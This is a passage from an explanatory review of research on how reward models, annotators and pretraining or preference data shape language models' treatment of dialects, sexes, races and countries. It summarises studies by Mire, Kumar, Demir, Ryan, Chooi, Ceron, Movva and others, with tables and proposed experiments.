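A reward model can also react to how people write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They started from 1,843 RewardBench examples, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A program then rewrote the examples in the dialect, using ten rules for grammar and ten for spelling. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

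All 17 models picked the preferred answer less often in the rewritten version than in the original. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, ranged from 1 to 7, and was statistically significant for 12 models. In the PIN example, one model scored a refusal higher in the original version but scored the answer that disclosed the PIN higher in the rewritten one. Such mistakes mean worse service for speakers of the dialect, but they don't show that a model values those speakers less.

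The models also gave lower scores to African American Language itself. Mire and colleagues measured this with Cohen's d, which is the average difference divided by the spread in the data. A d of 0.8 or more is conventionally considered large. On the rewritten examples, every model scored the mainstream version of an answer higher, with a d between 0.44 and 1.03. They did so even when the prompt was in African American Language, with a d between 0.34 and 0.85. An assistant trained on such scores would tend to answer users of the dialect in mainstream English.

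Some speakers of the dialect might want chatbots to use standard English. Mire and colleagues mention a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

The result depends heavily on the rewriting program. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 texts that people had written in the dialect, mostly Twitter posts, each paired with a mainstream English version written by other people. On these pairs, nine models favoured the dialect, six favoured mainstream English and two favoured neither. The rewriting rules produce spellings such as "uploat", which a reward model could penalise as typing errors, and human judges had earlier rated the naturalness of the spelling rules' output at only 3 out of 5. The human-written texts are limited too, because they are mostly tweets without a prompt, unlike what a reward model normally scores.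 Overall, the evidence supports the drop in accuracy fairly well but doesn't establish a general bias against the dialect.

### Answers that begin with "I am a woman"

Both of these studies used finished reward models whose training data the researchers didn't control. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained their own so they could compare datasets. They put a sentence such as "I am a woman." at the start of an answer and had the reward model compare it with the same answer beginning "I am a man." Some of the training data came from Reddit posts asking for advice, with other users' upvotes on the comments serving as the preferences.

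For a Llama 2 model trained on Reddit's legal advice forum, the results were as follows.

| One copy begins | The other copy begins | The first copy wins |
|---|---|---|
| I am a woman | (nothing added) | 98.8% |
| I am a man | (nothing added) | 93.0% |
| I am a woman | I am a man | 90.5% |
| I am black | (nothing added) | 99.4% |
| I am white | (nothing added) | 90.6% |
| I am black | I am white | 79.4% |

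Much of this has little to do with any particular group. "I am a man" and "I am white" also beat the plain answer more than nine times in ten, so the model gives higher scores to almost any personal opening, perhaps because comments in which people describe themselves get more upvotes. A win also shows only which score is higher, not by how much. Since the two copies are otherwise identical, even a tiny effect from the opening could decide every comparison.

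To test whether the model's preference did more than break ties, Kumar and colleagues attached the openings to answers of different quality. Without any openings, the model picked the better answer 79% of the time. This fell to 69% when the better answer began "I am white" and the worse one "I am black", and rose to 86% when the openings were swapped. With "man" on the better answer and "woman" on the worse, the figure was 70%, and swapping them raised it to 85%. The model therefore gave up some quality to favour answers presented as coming from women and Black people.

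Which groups scored higher depended on the training data. Models trained on any of the four Reddit forums in the study scored "woman" above "man", and they generally scored "black" above "hispanic" and "hispanic" above "white". Models trained on a dataset from Anthropic, in which the answers came from a language model, scored answers higher when they had no personal opening. Among the openings, they scored "woman" slightly above "man" or scored the two similarly, but they scored "white" above "black". It is odd for an AI model to state its race, whichever race it names, so oddness alone can't explain why "white" scored above "black". Kumar and colleagues started from base models with differing preferences, but training on the Reddit data made those preferences largely alike.

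They also found a fairly simple remedy. They made three extra copies of each training example, added random openings to both answers and kept the original preference. After training on this larger dataset, the reward model hardly distinguished between groups and was almost as accurate as before. Training with openings about sex also reduced the effect of openings about race. This fits the theoretical point that such preferences persist because ordinary data contain few examples that would correct them.

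### Which score differences can reach an assistant

Some differences in how a reward model scores groups can't affect the assistant trained with it. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, using a recent reward model from the Chinese developer Skywork, built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or white, or female or male, and kept the pairs where the right answer should be the same, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The reward model then scored each answer under both prompts, except for answers that mentioned race or sex.

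The same answer scored higher when the prompt presented the user as white in 69% of cases, and higher when it presented the user as male in 74%. The average advantage was about 0.24 points in both comparisons. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, so an advantage shared by every answer to a white user's question cancels out, just as a constant added to both scores does in the Bradley-Terry formula.

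But the advantage wasn't uniform. Answers written for the white prompt gained 0.331 on average when the reward model scored them under that prompt instead of the Black one. Answers written for the Black prompt gained only 0.153. Changing the user's race therefore shifts the comparison between the two kinds of answer by

$$0.331 - 0.153 = 0.178$$

This part, which doesn't cancel, means that the reward model scores each kind of answer higher under the prompt for which the language model wrote it. An assistant can therefore raise its score by giving white and Black users different answers. The corresponding shift for sex was 0.291.

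Demir and colleagues then trained a small model against these scores. They first fine-tuned a Qwen3 base model on 10,000 conversations that contained no reference to people, so that it treated groups nearly alike. After 1,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, its yes-or-no decisions about people depended more on their race and sex than at the start. Four modified methods slowed this increase, but none prevented it. The starting model was also unhelpful, and its answers may have depended little on anything in the prompt. Still, the experiment shows that optimising for general quality can widen differences between groups, though a wider gap could favour either group.

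### A ranking of countries that stayed in the reward model

In an older study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) traced preferences about countries from Starling, a 2023 reward model, to the assistant trained on it. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in each of 181 countries as the answer. They averaged each country's rank across the questions, reversing the order for unfavourable ones.

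Starling ranked only Morocco above the United States. Western Sahara, North Korea, Turkmenistan and the Central African Republic came last. Starling's order closely matched American opinion of about twenty countries in Gallup polls, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023. This match did not require American annotators, because GPT-4 had ranked the answers in Starling's preference data. Starling's preferences were also milder than the order suggests. A country placed at random would have an average rank of 91. The United Kingdom, the highest of the polled countries, averaged 68, and North Korea averaged 152.

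The assistant trained on Starling's scores did not adopt this ranking. Ryan and colleagues ranked countries for each language model by how predictable each answer was under that model. The assistant's ranking was far closer to those of other models with the same base model than to Starling's. They conclude that the reward model had little influence because the training prompts seldom raised such questions. This is a real example of the gap between optimisation prompts and rescue questions described in the theory.

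Dialect differences also came mostly from a stage other than preference training. Ryan and colleagues had models read transcripts of a word-guessing game, played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English, and name the secret word. The base models did about equally badly on all three dialects, with gaps of around 1 percentage point, but after post-training the gap reached as much as 17.1 points. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the change, and preference training made little further difference. In one Mistral model, supervised fine-tuning raised scores by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian.

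### Why finished assistants often lean the other way

Assistants in the rescue and hiring tests mostly favoured Black people over white people and women over men, and GPT-4o ranked Nigerian lives first and American lives last. Several of these reward models show the opposite preference on race, sex or country. Only the models trained on Reddit clearly match the assistants on both race and sex.

Part of the conflict disappears when we look at what the reward model scores. A rescue question names the groups in the prompt, and the answer is a single letter, so a penalty for writing "Black people" in an answer can't affect a choice between "A" and "B". Dialect is also a separate matter, because the same assistant can mark down a way of writing that is common in a group and still favour applicants it identifies as members, as Arcuschin and colleagues' results suggest.

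Harmlessness data could produce both the low word scores and the high rescue values. Suppose annotators reject answers that insult or threaten Black people. A reward model might learn to give the name "Black people" a low score, which would push it down a list of greatest things. The model might also learn to give a low score to any answer that harms Black people, and so prefer the option in which they survive. If the data contain fewer rejected answers about harm to white people, the model would penalize that harm less. Nobody has tested this explanation.

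Another explanation is that the researchers examined the wrong reward models. The companies behind GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini haven't released the ones that trained those assistants, and the open ones vary too much to stand in for them. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven earlier reward models on questions that invite a stereotype, such as whether a Christian or a Muslim probably planted a bomb when the text doesn't reveal who did. The models showed different biases, though they were more alike in which American social groups' opinions they matched, agreeing most with Southerners with less formal education. Kumar and colleagues' results also suggest that reward models vary, since changing the dataset was enough to reverse the order of "black" and "white". An undisclosed reward model could therefore favour the same groups as the assistant it trained.

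Later training might also reverse a reward model's ranking, for instance through example answers about fairness or further rounds with different data. This explanation has the least support of the three. Starling's assistant did not pick up a ranking, but that is different from reversing one, and the training in Demir and colleagues' experiment widened differences between groups.

A direct test would be easy to run on any open reward model, but none of these six studies ran one. Researchers could give the model the rescue questions, have it score "A" and "B" as answers, and calculate exchange rates from the scores, as Mazeika and colleagues did from an assistant's choices. They could then train an assistant on those scores and measure its rates before and after. If the reward model's rates already favored the same groups as the assistant's, preference data would be a much more likely source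 of the ranking. If the reward model's rates were close to 1 and the assistant's weren't, the ranking would have to come from somewhere else.

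## Studies of the annotators who supply the preferences

Nigeria, Pakistan and India come first in GPT-4o's ranking of lives, and AI companies send a lot of annotation work to lower-income countries. One possible explanation for the ranking is that annotators preferred answers kinder to people like themselves, and the model learned to value groups as they do.

A similar theory about vocabulary is better known. The journalist Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT overuses the word "delve" because companies hire annotators in countries like Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called this "a pretty solid theory". For the conjecture about lives to be true, annotators would have to pass on a judgement about people as well as a habit of writing.

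One coincidence favours the idea that annotators influenced GPT-4o's ranking of countries. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) reports that workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan lost access to Remotasks, an annotation platform run by the American company Scale AI, in March 2024. Nigeria and Pakistan are the top two countries in GPT-4o's ranking, and Kenya wasn't among the eleven countries tested. But companies look for annotators where wages are low, so a model that responded to poverty alone would produce much the same order. Testing more countries could help separate the two explanations. If annotators are the cause, Kenya and the Philippines, which both have many annotators, should outrank equally poor countries that have few.

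### Who the annotators are

InstructGPT's annotators are still among the better documented for a commercial model. Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary survey by Ouyang and colleagues. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and none was Nigerian or Pakistani. About three quarters were under 35. This was a small group working on a 2022 model, and GPT-4o's annotators may have been quite different.

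Newer disclosures mostly describe the industry and seldom identify who worked on which model. SOMO, a Dutch research centre, counted almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 such companies. Kenyans still do much of this work, according to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, published in 2026. But AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes people in Portugal, the United States, Britain, Argentina and Germany who train models through Outlier, which Scale AI owns.

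"Annotation" also covers several jobs, many of which produce no preference data. Brookings notes that the Kenyan workers whose low pay for OpenAI work caused a scandal in 2023 were training content filters. A filter is trained to recognise harmful text, not to judge which of two acceptable answers is better. The worker whom 404 Media profiles spent eight hours a day labelling pornography. Evidence that a company hired people in Kenya therefore doesn't show that they chose between its model's answers.

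Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) write in *PLURAL* that public preference data, by contrast, comes disproportionately from Western, English-speaking people. Even in PRISM, a dataset built for diversity with participants in 75 countries, over 65% are white and more than 40% live in the United States or Britain. Hern's account of outsourced labour may also be right, since it concerns commercial contractors, while these datasets are mostly for research. Outsiders can't say which nationality was most common among GPT-4o's annotators, or whether any formed a majority.

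### How instructions limit annotators' own views

Companies don't usually pay annotators to express their personal taste. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, gave their contractors written instructions and used a screening test to choose people who were good at spotting harmful answers and sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for using annotators. A developer may want them to apply its own judgement to more examples than its staff could handle. It may want them to provide evidence about facts or about what a population prefers. Or it may think they have the authority to decide how the model should behave. The reason affects whom the developer hires, how it words the questions and how it checks the work. For example, a developer can treat disagreement between annotators as error if they are meant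 to apply its judgement, but not if it wants to learn what different people prefer.

Developers who take the first approach will remove some national leanings. An annotator who kept choosing answers that flattered Pakistan, against the instructions and most colleagues' choices, would look careless. But comparing annotators with each other can't catch a leaning that most of them share, and instructions only limit choices on the matters they mention. When two answers are equally accurate and polite, but one is a little warmer about someone's country, annotators probably follow their own feelings.

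### Nigerian English in two versions of Llama

Chooi used the Remotasks closure as a natural experiment, a comparison set up by outside events rather than by a researcher. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, almost eight months before Nigerians lost access, and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, more than four months after. Llama 3 came out only six weeks after the closure, so Chooi left it out in case Nigerians had worked on it.

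The base model and the finished assistant from each family answered the same prompts from two public test sets. Chooi counted pairs of neighbouring words in the answers, such as "it is" and "such as", and compared their frequencies with those in samples of written Nigerian and American English. The measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

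$P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of frequencies, $M$ is their average, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence used in the RLHF objective, here with base-2 logarithms. The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two texts have no word pair in common.

A model's lean towards Nigerian English is its distance to American English minus its distance to Nigerian English. The difference-in-difference method measures how much this lean changed between the base model and the assistant, and compares the change between the two families.

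| Model | Distance to Nigerian English | Distance to American English | Lean towards Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 assistant | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 assistant | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The two base models had the same lean. Post-training raised it by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1, as one would expect if Nigerians had helped to train only Llama 2. But post-training moved both models away from both samples. Llama 2 moved towards Nigerian English only relative to American English, from which it moved away by twice as much. The changes are very small, and Chooi gives no margin of error for them.

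"It is" and "is not" were typical of the Nigerian sample and the Llama 2 assistant, while "it's a" and "it's not" were typical of the American sample and the Llama 3.1 assistant. Most Nigerians learn English at school, where formal writing is a sign of education, so Nigerian annotators might well prefer answers without contractions. But younger Nigerians may not share this preference. In one survey at a Nigerian college, 87% of students used contractions in their writing.

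Chooi argues that if post-training always made models more formal, both families would have lost contractions. That is fair, but Meta could also have asked for a friendlier tone in the newer model. The two samples may also differ in subject matter, which Chooi lists as a key limitation. The American list also includes "I was", "and then" and "trying to", which look like the language of stories. The Nigerian list has "such as", "can be" and "should be", which are common in explanations. Some of the lean may therefore reflect a difference between explaining and storytelling rather than between Nigeria and America.

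The counts for "delve" are inconclusive. Word pairs containing it were about four times as common in the Nigerian sample as in the American one, but the Nigerian sample had only five occurrences and the far larger American sample had 22. The count rose from 1 in the Llama 2 base model to 7 in the Llama 2 assistant, and from 2 to 12 for Llama 3.1. Adjusted for the amount of text, these increases were about eightfold and sixfold. One more "delve" from the Llama 2 base model would have cut its increase to about fourfold. The Llama 3.1 assistant also used the word more often than the Llama 2 assistant, although Llama 3.1 presumably had no Nigerian annotators.

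A more basic uncertainty is who trained these models. Chooi infers that Meta used Scale AI from the company's wide use in the industry and Meta's later purchase of 49% of it. Nigerians could also have worked on Llama 3.1 through another company. Meta changed other parts of its training between the two releases, including the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the Llama 2 models in the comparison had 13 billion parameters, against 8 billion for Llama 3.1. With only two model families, no analysis can separate the effects of these changes from those of the closure. The result is still a reasonable hint that annotators affected style, and the comparison is worth repeating with other varieties of English. Chooi suggests that Kenyan English should show the same drift, but that Philippine English shouldn't, because Filipinos kept their access to Remotasks.

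### Do annotators like the words that models overuse?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, approached the question from the annotators' side. They had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of almost 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the assistant's. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 and 124.9 times, respectively. The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of them were also more frequent in its text than in the human-written abstracts.

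To find out whether annotators could be responsible, the researchers recruited 400 people through the survey platform Prolific, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia. The participants chose between two versions of an abstract that were similar in length and content, but one had many of these words and the other had few. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants and hurried answers, 4,039 choices remained. Participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

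The link between the two halves of the study is weaker than this suggests. The main statistical test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but it tests whether 52.4% differs from zero rather than from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split, which could easily happen by chance. Participants also chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most.

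If the preference is real, optimisation with a beta of 0.1 could raise the 52.4% majority to about 72%. But Juzek and Ward had no comparison group from richer countries, so they cannot tell whether the choices reflect the participants' background or whether anyone skimming unfamiliar science would make them. If anyone would, replacing Nigerian annotators with Americans would make no difference.

### Ratings from different social groups

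The evidence that annotators matter is better for judgements of tone and harm, which are closer to group valuations than contractions are. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. The model had no safety training, so some answers were offensive. Each participant rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, stereotyping, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness. In about 85% of cases, people who rated the same answer gave it different scores.

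The researchers then trained separate models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from two groups at a time, such as women and men. They repeated this with seven starting models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

| Groups compared | Difference in their ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men saw 18% less toxicity | Women's model less toxic by 3.5 points |
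| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives saw 27% more emotional awareness | Liberals' model more emotionally aware by 4.9 points |
| White and Black people | Black participants saw 44% more emotional awareness | White participants' model more emotionally aware by 4.6 points |

The percentages in the middle column come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not distances on the five-point scale. The points in the last column are percentage points.

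Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than white participants did, but the model trained on white participants' ratings displayed more of it. In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored higher. This makes sense if preference training learns from contrasts, since an annotator who rates almost every answer as emotionally aware gives the model little information for distinguishing good answers from bad. A model therefore doesn't just copy its annotators' attitudes, and inferring those attitudes from its behaviour is risky. The scoring model's standard for emotional awareness may also have been closer to that of white or liberal participants, although human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time.

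Within every group, annotators agreed only moderately about toxicity. How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 24.2 points, while training on the majority's rating lowered it by 15.8. That gap is more than twice the one between the model trained on women's ratings and the one trained on men's.

These effects were limited to the quality that participants had rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no significant difference to emotional awareness, and training on different political or racial groups' ratings of emotional awareness made no significant difference to toxicity. If such effects are generally this narrow, annotators' judgements of everyday answers are unlikely to change how a model answers rescue questions. But some training has wider effects. Phan, Kim and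 colleagues' training on political even-handedness also changed a model's exchange rates. Ali and colleagues included country in their regression but report no difference between Americans and Germans.

### Moral judgements from different countries

The closest study to a test of annotators' nationality concerns everyday morality. In *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, Jinnai (2024) used two collections of short sentences with moral judgements from crowdworkers, one from Japan and the other from the United States, Canada and Britain. To separate the effect of country from that of language, Jinnai machine-translated each collection into the other's language, then trained three instruction-tuned Japanese models on each of the four versions. The table shows how often the models then agreed with Japanese workers' judgements of new sentences.

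| Training data | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese judgements, in Japanese | 78.4% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Japanese judgements, in English | 67.7% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| Western judgements, in Japanese | 49.1% | 63.2% | 75.5% |
| Western judgements, in English | 53.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

On the Japanese test, every model did better after training on Japanese judgements in English than on Western judgements in Japanese, though the difference was less than a point for Swallow. The annotators' country therefore seems to have mattered more than the language. For example, the Japanese data class "I'm addicted to gambling" as wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not, but CALM2 did after training on the Japanese data. However, the two collections contain different sentences from different crowdwork platforms, so models trained on the Japanese collection had also trained on sentences like those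 in the test. Even on the Western test, Swallow did best after training on Japanese judgements.

Jinnai also trained CALM2 on ordinary chatbot requests, using a reward model whose training messages were only about 0.4% Japanese. CALM2's agreement with Japanese moral judgements still rose from 55.6% to 72.1%. Annotators from outside Japan moved the model towards Japanese opinion, presumably because they share most everyday morality with people in Japan.

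Preference data can give a model national values when the comparisons are about values. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to turn individual people's answers to a large international survey into preference pairs, keeping only questions about what people ought to do. They trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. In answers to practical dilemmas, such as whether to give employees equal bonuses, the trained models came closer to their country's profile in an unrelated survey of managers, with up to 27.7% less error than strong alternative methods. Ordinary annotation contains far fewer comparisons of this kind, so it should have a weaker effect on a model's national values.

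*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that Chinese models gave answers reflecting American values on questionnaires about morality and society, which cautions against predicting a model's values from where its developer is based. The researchers could only speculate about the causes, which may include training text, fine-tuning and distillation from American models. Distillation would also complicate the annotator hypothesis, because a model could pick up the preferences of annotators who worked for a different company.

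### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

Annotators can probably affect a model's style and can certainly affect how it handles tone and toxicity. No study seems to have linked their nationality to how a model values lives. GPT-4o's ranking therefore isn't evidence of what Nigerian or Pakistani annotators believe, and their presence in the industry doesn't explain it.

To study questions of style, Chooi proposes training identical models on preferences from different English-speaking populations, which is the right basic design. For group valuations, researchers could recruit annotators in Nigeria, India, the United States and Germany, matched for age, education and fluency in English. Everyone would compare the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. Most of the pairs should be answers to everyday requests, with some that mention countries and none about rescue. The annotators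 would also answer the rescue questions themselves, to show whether they favour their own country at all.

The researchers would then train a separate copy of the same fine-tuned model on each country's preferences. They would measure each copy's exchange rates before and after, using questions that state the fate of both groups and include a neutral option. They would also train models on preferences from random halves of a single country's annotators, to show how far chance alone can move a ranking. A gap between countries would count only if it were larger than the gap between halves. If annotators pass on a preference for their own people, the Nigerian-trained model should move towards Nigerians and the American-trained one towards Americans. If every copy put Nigerians first, the annotators' nationality wouldn't explain that ranking.

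Cheaper versions could start from existing data. PRISM links the ratings of 1,500 people to their country, demographic details and a written account of their values, as *PRISM-X* (2026) describes. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) used it to train reward models for seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel, and researchers could test those models with rescue questions. But PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so a difference between countries might come from what people chose to discuss. Agarwal and colleagues' models for India, Brazil and Japan would also be useful, because all three countries are in GPT-4o's chart. However, language models wrote the preference pairs used for those three countries, so any ranking could have come from those language models instead of the people surveyed.

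## What the training texts contain

A group ranking could also start earlier, in the pretraining text. Nobody seems to have searched a whole training set for judgements about whose life counts for more. But researchers have measured the politics of such sets and examined what annotators reward.

### Political texts in open training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three model families with open training data. They chose these families because the pretraining sets don't overlap, so a leaning common to all three can't come from one shared dataset.

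The researchers drew 500,000 random documents from OLMo 3's main pretraining set and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The labels depended on a document's vocabulary ("estate tax" or "death tax", for example), its positions, and which sides of an issue it covered. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the dataset's political stances and those of the model trained on it.

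| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left per right | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
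| Preference data | OLMo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

On average, about 5.4% of the pretraining documents took a political side, compared with 2.5% of the post-training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about three to one on average, but the two post-training sets raised that average. In the pretraining text alone, the ratio was about two to one.

The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifiers identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones in a set of news articles rated by human experts. Ceron and colleagues also counted articles by outlet, and in RefinedWeb those from left-leaning outlets outnumbered the others about six to one. This count adds little evidence, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list lean left and they counted only articles that the classifiers had already marked as political.

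To measure the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, across different wordings and instructions. For the datasets, another language model judged whether each political document supported or opposed eight broad policies. A dataset's stance on a policy is

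$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

where $S$ is the number of documents in favour and $O$ the number against. If 75 documents support a larger welfare state and 25 oppose it, the stance is 0.5.

OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions, but its answers were less consistent and showed no significant stance on two of the eight policies. Post-training mostly strengthened this leaning. This fits the training data, in which the example answers took a stronger stance than the pretraining text on five of the policies. Only OLMo 3 had open data for every stage, so the pattern across stages was observed in only one model family.

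### Why a match is not proof of cause

A base model learns only from text, so in one sense the text must be the cause of its political leanings, but a correlation can't show which property of the text matters. It might be the proportion of left-leaning documents, how well those documents are argued, or which kinds of document resemble a question in a voting guide. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations associative rather than causal.

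The correlations are also easier to obtain than they look. Each is calculated from only eight points, one per policy. The left generally supports four of these policies, such as environmental protection, and opposes three others, such as tighter limits on migration. Almost any left-leaning text will therefore correlate strongly with any left-leaning model, whether or not the model was trained on it.

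The four pretraining sets also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average. Let $r_{12}$ be the correlation between a model and its own training text, and $r_{23}$ the correlation between that text and a second dataset. The correlation between the model and the second dataset then can't be lower than

$$r_{12}\,r_{23}-\sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}$$

With 0.92 and 0.96, this comes to 0.77. OLMo 3 would match text it was not trained on almost as well as its own training text. Only training on deliberately altered data can distinguish between these possibilities.

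A political stance is also only a proxy for how much a person values a group. Someone who wants higher taxes on the rich doesn't usually want rich people to die, and none of the eight policies is about whose life to save.

The part of the study most relevant to human groups is its list of topics. Left-leaning documents often dealt with the rights of racial and sexual minorities, or with how the media represent women and people of colour. Right-leaning ones paid more attention to Christianity, taxes and guns. Minorities and women may therefore appear in a model's training texts mainly where writers call for them to be treated better. That would fit the usual rankings by race and sex, and perhaps the low value GPT-4o places on Christians. But the researchers didn't measure how the documents portray these groups, and a writer can sympathise with a group's cause without judging that its members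 should survive first.

### What annotators reward

Preference training learns from the contrast between two answers, so the relevant quantity in preference data is the value gap, the difference in expressed values between the preferred and rejected answers. If both answers lean left equally, the pair does not push the model to the left. The share of left-leaning text is therefore the wrong measure for this data.

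Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such differences in seven public preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other in each pair. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learned to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features. The researchers had a language model name each feature from examples, and used a regression to estimate how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held equal.

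Most of the preferences found in these datasets concern style and helpfulness. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, headings and lists raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. PRISM's annotators disliked both firm opinions on contested subjects and refusals to give an opinion.

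Across the seven datasets, 160 features had names that passed a test of accuracy, and 98 of them predicted annotators' choices. None amounts to a preference for one nationality, race or religion over another. The nearest are these:

- **Male characters or subjects:** no effect, in a dataset called Tulu 3.
- **Leaving out social justice, the environment and AI:** a gain of 5 points, in Community Alignment.
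- **Mentioning children:** a gain of 8 points, in Helpful and Harmless.
- **Neutral discussion of religion:** a gain of 9 points, in PRISM.

This is decent evidence against a strong, common preference between groups in these datasets, but it can't exclude a rare one. Hardly any of the features appear in fewer than 2% of pairs, so the analysis would probably miss a preference that appears in one pair in a thousand, even though that amounts to 160 comparisons in a dataset of 160,000 pairs. The features also explain some datasets poorly. For Helpful and Harmless, they achieved only 30% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

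Answers in Community Alignment that stressed environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, such as one about what to wear to a formal event. A reward model could still attribute the losses to sustainability itself and learn to mark it down everywhere.

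Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* that groups appear unevenly in the Helpful and Harmless data. Crowdworkers produced one part of the data by asking a model for help and the other by trying to provoke harmful answers, often with racist language. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, while "American", "old" and "young" were more common in the requests for help.

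The researchers trained three small, older models on the dataset with DPO. The one based on GPT-2 then refused 92% of harmless questions that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. When the researchers removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, this model's refusals on a general set of harmless questions fell from 34% to 23%. Its refusals of harmful questions also fell, so the smaller amount of safety data may explain part of the change. A second model improved slightly and the third didn't. The experiment shows preference data producing unequal treatment that no annotator asked for, although refusing to discuss a group isn't the same as placing a low value on it.

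Annotators also tended to reject discriminatory answers. *SEAL* (2024) analyzed 160,800 pairs from the same dataset and found that 1.3% of preferred answers (about 2,100) were discriminatory, against 2.4% of rejected ones (about 3,900). The figures aren't broken down by which groups the answers insulted. If those groups were mostly minorities, that would support the untested idea that harmlessness data produce the high rescue values.

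*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that seems to contradict this. A classifier trained to label the main value in each conversation chose justice and rights for 1.76% of both the preferred and the rejected versions. But these figures would probably be equal regardless of what the annotators preferred, because the classifier read at most the first 128 tokens and the two versions of a conversation are identical until the final answer.

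All these datasets are public. The data used to train the most popular assistants come from professional workforces, as Lambert notes, and may contain quite different comparisons.

### Why large models resemble one another

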